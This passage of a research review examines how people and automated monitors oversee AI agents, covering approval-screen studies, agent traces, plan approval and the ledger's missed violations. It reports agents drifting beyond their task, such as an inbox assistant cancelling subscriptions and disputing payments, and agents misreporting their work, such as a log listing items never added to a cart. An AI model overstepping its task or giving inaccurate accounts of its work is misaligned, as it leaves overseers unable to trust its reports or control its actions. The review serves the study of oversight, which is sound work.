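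The statement doesn't call the request a violation. The operator still has to compare it with the restriction and decide.

In the staff survey case, the same screen could have shown that the spreadsheet combines each person's comments with their department and years of service, and that step seven would share it with eighteen managers. An operator who read this might have thought of the two lawyers. But the only restrictions the screen shows are those the user wrote down, and the director never mentioned the firm's promise of anonymity. The monitor would have had no restriction to check the file against, so it would have returned "allowed".

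### Eighty volunteers and four screens

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The first screen showed a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third also added the user's restriction and a complete log of events in time order. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence.

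After two practice trials, each participant decided on 12 requests, six benign and six malicious. The scenarios covered email and calendar work, cloud documents and procurement. They had up to 12 steps and included both local and cumulative violations. Participants decided before the proposed action would run, as an operator does with an approval prompt, but they were judging prepared scenarios and had nothing of their own at risk.

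| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | d′ | Median decision time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

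The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means more demanding work. The d′ values measure how well people told unsafe requests from benign ones, and are calculated from the approval counts. With the ledger, for example, participants refused 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of benign ones, so d′ is 0.70 − (−1.07), or 1.77.

Participants with more informative screens also refused more requests of every kind, which would reduce unsafe approvals even without better understanding. Based on the d′ values, ledger users would have approved about 43% of unsafe requests if they had refused 14.2% of benign ones but been no better than people with the conventional prompt at telling the two apart. They approved 24%. Greater readiness to refuse therefore accounts for about 12 percentage points of the 31-point difference in unsafe approvals between the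 two screens, and better discrimination accounts for the other 19.

The sample is too small to be sure of this split. The difference in d′ between the conventional prompt and the ledger is about 0.5, and the margin of error would be about as large even if all the decisions were independent, which they were not because each person made twelve. However, d′ rises at every step from the barest screen to the fullest, which supports the finding.

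The study also had far more violations than an operator would normally see. If one request in a thousand were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as in the study, operators would refuse about 185 benign requests for every violation they stopped. This figure is almost the same for the conventional prompt and the ledger. The ledger would catch more violations but also cause more interruptions. In practice the rates would change, because people become less willing to raise an alarm when targets are rare. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary the share of violations.

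### More information or better organisation

Most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt. Reorganising the same facts into the ledger lowered it by another 8.3 points.

The effect of reorganisation is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it changed unsafe approvals by −7.9 points. Under their statistical model, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying between −19.7 and 3.8 points (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes no effect and even a small increase in unsafe approvals. For benign requests, the adjusted difference is −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5, so the ledger might also noticeably reduce approvals of legitimate work. The analyses were exploratory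 because the researchers had not registered a plan beforehand.

The evidence that the ledger saves time is somewhat stronger. Ledger users decided about 5.4 seconds faster than log users (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds faster). They also answered more comprehension questions correctly, 81.7% versus 76.7%, though that difference could again be zero.

Both of the fuller screens require much more from the operator than a conventional prompt does. At the median times in the study, a person who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 with the conventional prompt. Few users would accept this from a coding agent that asks about every command. The fuller screens are more realistic for an agent that asks only before it sends, shares or deletes something.

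When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants did no better with the ledger than with the log, approving 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed when data pass through several intermediate files, and propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. But ledger users may have had no special trouble with long chains. They approved 23% of these requests, about the same as their overall rate of unsafe approvals, while log users did better on these requests than on the rest. With only 30 decisions per screen, chance could explain either pattern.

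### When the monitor misses something

In the user study, every statement on the ledger was correct. Hossain and colleagues tested separately, without human participants, whether the monitor could find violations. They used 120 requests that broke a restriction and 120 matched benign ones. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, so the cumulative cases were harder for the software too. Among the benign requests, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

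They then removed parts of the monitor to see what each contributed. Without the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without any accumulated record of earlier steps it caught only 16. Without the user's restriction, it caught 30, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in a separate test of 120 benign cases. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user forbade.

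The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In a simulation with two small language models, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs when nothing stopped them. When the monitor blocked every violation and every unknown, those figures fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 benign runs.

On the 240 test requests, blocking both violations and unknowns would stop 113 of the 120 bad requests and 7 of the 120 good ones, for a d′ of about 3.1. People who read correct statements on the ledger had a d′ of 1.77. The cases were different, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated check caught far more than the testers did. The result also depends on a complete record. When the monitor had access to only part of the agent's activity, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations,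 and blocking unknowns reduced completed benign work to 76.7%.

The seven missed violations raise the most serious objection to the ledger. For each one, the operator would see the restriction, the request and an official-looking summary that mentions no problem. This could be worse than a bare prompt, which doesn't imply that anything has been checked. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the danger and reply that operators must be able to inspect the evidence for every claim, and that the screen must show gaps. They also call for a study that gives people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

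Their reply works better for false claims than for omissions. If the summary wrongly says that the attachment contains only totals, an operator can open the supporting event and find the mistake. But if the monitor fails to connect the raw rows to the file, the summary leaves them out. The operator then has no claim to question and no event to open, and the screen can't show the gap because the monitor hasn't recognised it.

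Research on medical images suggests that omissions mislead people. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had radiologists read the same 90 chest x-rays several times, first alone and then with results they believed came from an AI system. For four patients with lung cancer, those results were falsely given as "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cases when working alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% when shown the false result. The analysis covers only five radiologists. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes the same over-reliance among people who read mammograms with a detection aid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. The ledger never labels a request normal, so its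 effect may be weaker, but nobody has measured it.

If flagged requests were blocked automatically, the operator would see only requests that had passed the monitor, and any violations among them would be ones it had missed. In the test, that would leave seven violations among 120 requests, even though half of the original requests were violations. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing. This looks like a better use of attention, since six of the eight unknowns in their test were violations.

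*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in AI research, where automated monitors do most of the reviewing and issues they miss may never reach a human reviewer. The paper proposes planting flaws and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. It reports that nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of the human reviewers.

### Tasks, operations and outcomes

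Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, gives a more general account of why step-by-step approval fails. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, but the software then asks them to approve single operations, such as running a command or opening a database. The harm appears in the outcome, which nobody was asked about. An approval record might show "forty-seven green lights" without showing what the approved operations lead to. Huang criticises the EU's AI Act for requiring effective human oversight of high-risk systems without specifying the level at which people should exercise it.

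The invoice case fits this description. The user authorised a summary for the auditor, the approval prompt was about sending report.csv, and sending it disclosed raw rows. The ledger shows the original restriction, the operation and its consequence on one screen, much as Huang would want. Its users still approved 24% of unsafe requests, so asking people about outcomes reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

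Huang would rather specify the expected outcome before the agent starts, and draws on *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework in which the person delegating a task first defines what evidence would show that the result is valid. Huang derives a strict test from this, under which a user who can't formally specify the expected outcome has given the agent a licence to act without defining a task.

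A formal specification is feasible for the invoices, because a program could check that the file contains one total for each supplier and nothing else. For the staff survey, the director would have had to think of small departments in advance, and would then have had little need for the check. Many useful tasks would fail Huang's test. The test is more convincing as a warning that, under a licence, somebody has to carry the risk of outcomes that nobody specified.

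A permission can also outlast the task that justified it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw a folder permission given to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, within the same session, and the permission was still there when the user returned to that session later. Someone who grants access so that the agent can sort a folder's contents has therefore also granted it for whatever they ask next. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

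Even a single operation can have an outcome that the prompt doesn't show. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do. For instance, a routine command to build a program may run a hidden script that reads the user's login keys. Their solution is a file system that holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so the user can review the combined effect of many steps and still reject it.

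On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect the staged changes noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user had to notice it. Staging works well for changes to files on the user's own computer, but it can't undo a sent email, so the request to send report.csv would still need a separate decision.

### Drift without a forbidden step

The invoice task has a written restriction and one step that breaks it, but some tasks go wrong without either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its assigned task one reasonable step at a time. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy an inbox. It archives old newsletters, unsubscribes from a few, cancels a paid subscription that one of them mentions, and then disputes the last payment with the bank. Each action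 follows sensibly from the one before, but cancelling the subscription and disputing the payment go beyond tidying an inbox.

Perez argues that every stop needs a trigger, meaning evidence that justifies intervening, and that no single step in such a sequence provides one. A rule that halts dangerous steps would therefore never take effect here. Perez calls for triggers that respond to patterns across steps, and cites evidence that a simple monitor can detect drift three to four steps before a violation.

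That evidence comes from *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated tasks in data handling, communication, system administration and code fixing. The paper's hypothetical example of drift is an agent that gathers customer feedback and emails a summary to the team through an outside service, with raw customer data still attached. Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It uses these, along with figures for that category of task, to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps early, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs.

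These figures support Perez less than they appear to. Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps by the tool and the type of file involved, without examining what the agent sent. An agent that read sensitive data and then emailed a properly cleaned summary could therefore be labelled a violator, which may help explain why all 100 communication runs counted as violations. The task's category alone also predicts most of the labels. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor may have learned little about drift beyond which kinds of task were usually labelled as violations.

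The study also tested a language model as a judge of each step. Given only the current action, the judge detected 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Given the three most recent actions, it detected 57.9% and wrongly flagged 47.1%, so its d′ fell from about 0.37 to 0.27. The samples are small and the doubtful labels affect this result too, but it suggests that history can make a judge flag more runs without making it better at telling violations from safe runs. Hossain's participants did benefit from history, and they saw it together with the restriction the user had written.

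Tests of drift also need to establish when stopping the agent would have been timely. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 records of agents at work, marks two points in each record, the first observable sign of risk and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. The window for a timely stop lies between them. In the invoice example, it opens when the agent copies the raw rows and closes when it sends the file. In the inbox example, it closes before the assistant contacts the bank, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it opened with the cancelled subscription or with the first newsletter the assistant unsubscribed from.

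## Reading an agent's steps and still missing the error

The ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested condenses an agent's history into one statement above the buttons. Most agents show far more, producing a trace of their plan, actions and explanations and leaving the user to read it. People often read the trace or test the result and still accept a wrong answer, even though a trace lets them look up any earlier step and could reveal mistakes that the current step doesn't. In several experiments, people who missed an error were about as confident as people who found one.

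### What Magentic-UI shows

Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) introduced the research interface mentioned earlier, whose agent browses the web and runs code. The user can plan with the agent, approve its irreversible actions, take over the browser, and run several tasks at once.

One part of the screen shows the trace as text. It starts with the task and the steps of the plan, then describes each action and summarises each group of actions. The other part shows the agent's browser live and screenshots taken at regular intervals. Clicking an icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, a final answer appears with a short account of how the agent reached it.

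*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this interface, each with 12 participants. All were employees of a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies, so there were 28 participants in total.

In the first study, participants had the agent run three tasks at the same time and could intervene whenever they liked. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

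The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

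The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Some people noticed a problem but did not act on it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and thought this defeated the point, but decided to trust the agent anyway. In the control loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, this is a failure to act on a risk the overseer has detected, and a clearer trace would not have prevented it.

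These figures measure how well the person and the agent did together. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not run the agent alone for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many errors the participants prevented. Correctness was also partly subjective. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough.

Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, which makes the live view much less useful. They would then have to catch up by reading the trace, which many found long and repetitive.

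### Three shorter summaries

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the trace and had people judge answers that the agent had already delivered.

- Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- Citation described the answer and how the agent reached it in a short text, with links to the supporting screenshots.
- Specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, for instance that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

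The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, Specification showed a tick for it.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Specification did best and took longest, but its users still missed about a third of the wrong answers. The ranking is also uncertain because each summary came with its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly. Users made 9 correct judgments out of 23 with Flowchart and 15 out of 23 with Specification, and Specification's questions about gyms may have been easier to check than Flowchart's question about dog genomes.

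On average, participants liked Specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when eight of them were also asked which display would best help them check an answer, they ranked the full trace first. They seem to have wanted access to the detail without having to read all of it.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six of the twelve participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

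This reasoning can fail because an agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly. For the aquarium, a good plan is to find the price of the annual passes, find the daily prices, multiply those by four visits and compare. An agent that guesses the child's price follows the same plan. In a flowchart, a box labelled "find the daily prices" would look the same whether the agent had found that price or guessed it.

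A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually come with one too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 54%.

Looking at the process does help when the agent has left out a step. One participant rejected a list of hikes supposedly recommended by people with children because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. Participants struggled when a summary included too little about the process. They went back to the original trace eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation.

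Supporting evidence could mislead people in a similar way. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the evidence on the screen, and several didn't open all the screenshots. One participant observed that an agent's citations lead people to check only the sources the agent used.

### Faster checking and false confidence

The third study tested a new interface that combined the full trace with the lists from Specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each answer.

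Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores and corrects for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Old trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
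| Time, errors found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

When participants found an error, they found it about 41 seconds faster with the new interface than with the old trace, but they didn't find more errors. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each. Accuracy rose slightly only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the old trace and none with the new interface.

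The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones, so confidence no longer indicated which accepted answers were wrong.

This result is based on only 22 missed errors, some participants missed more than one, and the interval barely excludes zero. The interval for how much faster participants found errors includes zero. Many participants also used the web to redo the task themselves, which may have made their accuracy on the two screens more similar. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday use.

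Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. Each tick only showed what the agent had recorded about its own work, but it looked like the result of an independent check. They suggest combining such an interface with questions that make people think before they accept an answer.

People also tended to check whatever was easy to check. For example, nine of the twelve participants verified calculations, but that doesn't help if the agent has correctly added up the wrong prices. Omissions were even harder to catch. One question asked which members of Apple's board had not held a top executive position at their companies when they joined. The correct answer had three names, and the agent gave one. A user could confirm that this person belonged on the list and still have no reason to suspect that two others were missing.

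A larger experiment found a similar mismatch between accuracy and confidence. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short statements that a language model had written about what must be true of a program's result. Participants judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. If rejecting a statement counts as raising an alarm, their d′ was about 0.6.

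Adding a plain-English explanation didn't improve programmers' accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgments than accurate ones did, and they raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. The programmers judged single lines of code, not traces, but the result suggests that a fluent explanation can reassure people without helping them judge.

### Code that passes its checks

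Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read its account. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether this is enough to catch errors. In the study, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the supplied checks didn't catch. In the remaining two it had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

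Participants had to get the code through the checks before handing it over, so they couldn't ignore a visible failure. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

How often people fixed the defect varied greatly by task. In one task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times in a gym's schedule, but its code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and the next starting at 10:00. One of 12 participants fixed this. In another, the code ignored refunds when adding up members' bills, and nine of 12 fixed it. Average confidence, however, stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5 on all six tasks. People handed over code with a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

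Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people feel, behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, and effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. People can feel thorough and visibly check the work but still miss the defect, because checking only helps if it produces evidence that would expose it.

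In the billing task, the code ignores refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund reveals this error because the balance should be zero and isn't, but the programmer still has to notice the wrong balance and fix the code. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't reveal the error, and neither does a test with a cancelled charge, although that test is sensible to try.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
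|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the required minimum, so few of them were simply careless. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant finished without testing anything specific to the task. A typical general check was asking the same agent to "check the code", which felt like verification even though the participant hadn't worked out what might be wrong.

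People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. The thoroughness ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others.

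Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they succeeded, 10.8 minutes versus 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into repairing the code. They went without typing for a larger share of the time on those tasks, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, so it would be hard for software to detect from such signals whether an operator is really checking.

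A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive.

Participants also improved during the session, catching 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code had performed. They checked equally often in both halves, but more of their later checks targeted the right risk. One said the feedback made them suspect a trap. The 39% may overstate how many silent defects people would catch in practice, because programmers rarely get such prompt feedback at work and two-thirds of the tasks in this study had a defect.

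### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In the studies described so far, the agent made the error. Web pages can also contain dark patterns, which are designs meant to mislead whoever uses them, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to advertising. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and tested whether a human supervisor helps an agent avoid them.

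Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on eight others. They did not know that the study was about manipulation. Participants watched a recording of Operator, which avoided delays and differences between runs. They could pause the recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip the rest to signal disagreement.

People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent, averaged over the 16 sites. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 sites, but in their figures the avoidance rate was higher with supervision on ten, 100% either way on four and lower on two.

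Much of this improvement may be due to the agent. In tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns. On the other five sites, it stopped to ask the user, and the supervisor's decision mattered most there.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked consent to advertising | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45% | 82% |
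| Subscription that requires data sharing | 25% | 50% |
| Data sharing hidden in long terms | 20% | 33% |
| Registration required before commenting | 40% | 25% |

Supervision helped on four of these five, but each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points. Most supervisors still missed the clause hidden in the terms. The registration result is open to interpretation because participants counted as avoiding the dark pattern only if they abandoned the task, and some people reasonably see creating an account as normal.

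Participants often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms, without having identified the manipulation. This is a sensible precaution, but every site in the study had a dark pattern, so the study couldn't measure how often the same caution would interrupt harmless work. Some of the improvement could have come from participants being more willing to stop the agent, without understanding the page any better.

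Supervising the agent also seemed to narrow people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one said of the others on the page, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's plan and its actions in separate panels. Eight people described switching between them and sometimes missing actions as they did so. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left less attention for the page.

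The evidence for this narrowing comes from interviews and questionnaires; the researchers didn't track eye movements. Participants reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of cases after supervising and 59% after working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The recording may also have caused some of the effect, because viewers couldn't scroll or open another tab to see what the agent had ignored. A user with a live browser could, but would have to think of it while the agent kept working.

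### Live intervention and later judgment

Of the studies described so far in this section, only the first Magentic-UI study let people intervene in a running agent. It had 12 participants and recorded whether the final result was right, not whether anyone stopped the agent in time. In the other two Magentic-UI studies, people judged finished answers. Dissanayake's programmers could repair the code before handing it over, but the agent had already finished writing it. Tang's participants made decisions during a task, but they were pausing or skipping a recording, which only simulates control over an agent.

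The error rates from finished work therefore don't measure how often operators fail to stop an agent when they should. They also don't show whether reviewing or live monitoring is harder, because a live operator sometimes notices things a reviewer would miss, as did the participant who was watching when the agent made its assumption about residency.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they plan the work with the agent, set limits in advance, monitor the agent in real time, and review its work afterwards.

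*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about live intervention. In the study, 48 people oversaw web agents on the live web under four arrangements. The arrangement more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but participants didn't become correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that, besides having the controls, people had to recognise while the agent was working that their judgment was needed.

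## Approving the plan compared with approving every step

A user who approves a plan judges the whole task before the agent has done anything. In the staff survey case, a plan would have listed the added columns and the eighteen managers on one page instead of across several prompts. It couldn't have included the two lawyers, because the agent wouldn't have opened the personnel list yet.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what people contribute when they review the plan, the individual actions, both or neither. The experiment had 248 participants from an online recruitment site.

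### Four ways to share the work

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer, and carried it out in a simulation.

Participants involved in planning could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started. They learned in the tutorial that splitting mattered because the agent would carry out only one action from a step that called for two.

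Participants who took part in execution saw each proposed action with three buttons. "Proceed" ran the action, "Feedback" let them type a comment and get a new proposal, and "Specify Action" let them choose a different action and fill in its details. After an action ran, they could have the agent redo the step or move on.

Of the 248 participants, 63 had no involvement, 64 were involved only in execution, 61 only in planning and 60 in both. Everyone did the same six tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. People in a pilot study had rated the first three as riskier. Only those three had flawed plans, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

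### A credit card payment in each group

In the payment task, the user wants to know the debt on a credit card, pay $12,000 towards it from a savings card, and see the bills due in the next 30 days. The user gives only the last five digits of the credit card's number. The agent's plan is to check the debt, make the payment and look up the bills. He et al. scored this plan 3 out of 5 because it has no step for finding the full card number.

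- With no involvement, the agent carried out the plan as written, and 78% of the results were correct.
- People involved only in execution saw the payment before it ran, with both card numbers and the amount, and could correct it. They got 72% right.
- People involved only in planning could add the missing step, but then had to accept whatever the agent did. They got 66% right.
- People involved in both could do either, and got 75% right.

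The differences aren't statistically significant, but there is no sign that people improved the payment. The average plan score after editing was 2.9, which means few people can have added the missing step.

### Repairs and damage

| Involvement | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct results | Trust matched plan quality | Trust matched result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| Execution only | 3.8 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
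| Planning only | 3.6 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

He and colleagues predicted that involvement at either stage would improve results and the calibration of trust (how well trust matches correctness). The data didn't support either prediction. The only significant difference in the table is that involvement in planning made plans slightly worse. The last column leaves out plans that participants had damaged.

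Of the 124 people involved in execution, 114 changed at least one action, but their involvement clearly changed the results in only three tasks.

In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. When participants weren't involved in execution, 6% of results were correct with the original plan and 3% with an editable one. Approving each action raised these figures to 23% and 22%, but more than three-quarters of these participants still ended up with the wrong trip.

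In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent made only the first. Nobody who had to use the original plan got a correct result, even when they approved every action, because they couldn't add an action that no step called for. Among people who could split the step, 10% to 13% got it right.

The alarm plan was already correct, and editing made it worse. Correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people weren't involved in execution, and from 89% to 82% when they were. Changing a good plan is much like stopping an agent unnecessarily, and a screen full of editing tools may lead people to think something needs fixing. Some of the difference could be chance, since the two editing groups did the same planning work but their alarm plans averaged 4.3 and 4.8.

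Involvement also had drawbacks. People were less confident in the plan if they had worked on it, and less confident in the execution if they had supervised it. On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, people reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration when they were involved in planning, and mainly more effort when they were involved in execution.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, cites this experiment when it recommends automatic planning with user involvement in execution for many critical systems. The results only weakly support this recommendation. The group using this arrangement got 53% right, compared with 54% for no user involvement and 56% for involvement in both planning and execution. The arrangement's advantage comes largely from the trip task, and it failed every time in the currency task.

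### Did plausible plans mislead people?

He et al. suggest that people trusted flawed plans because the plans were clear and well organised. One participant wrote that they mostly left the default plans as they were because "they looked fine".

In the study by He and colleagues, participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with a score of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. Half of the six original plans scored 5, so a person who trusted all of them would be right 50% of the time, about as often as every group was.

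In the published figures, the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones. Their d′ was therefore roughly zero, meaning they could barely tell the two apart.

It's less clear that their trust was misplaced. These are the figures for the group with no involvement:

| Task | Plan score | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
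| Currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The measure shows whether people agreed with the researchers' score, although the question was about the result. It counts trust in the credit card plan as miscalibrated, even though the people who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, and trust in the trip plan as calibrated, even though that trip nearly always went wrong.

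The currency plan fits the explanation best, since it always failed and 89% of people trusted it. But it reads well because it does cover both transactions. Its flaw comes from the prototype's rule of one action per step, which people may have forgotten.

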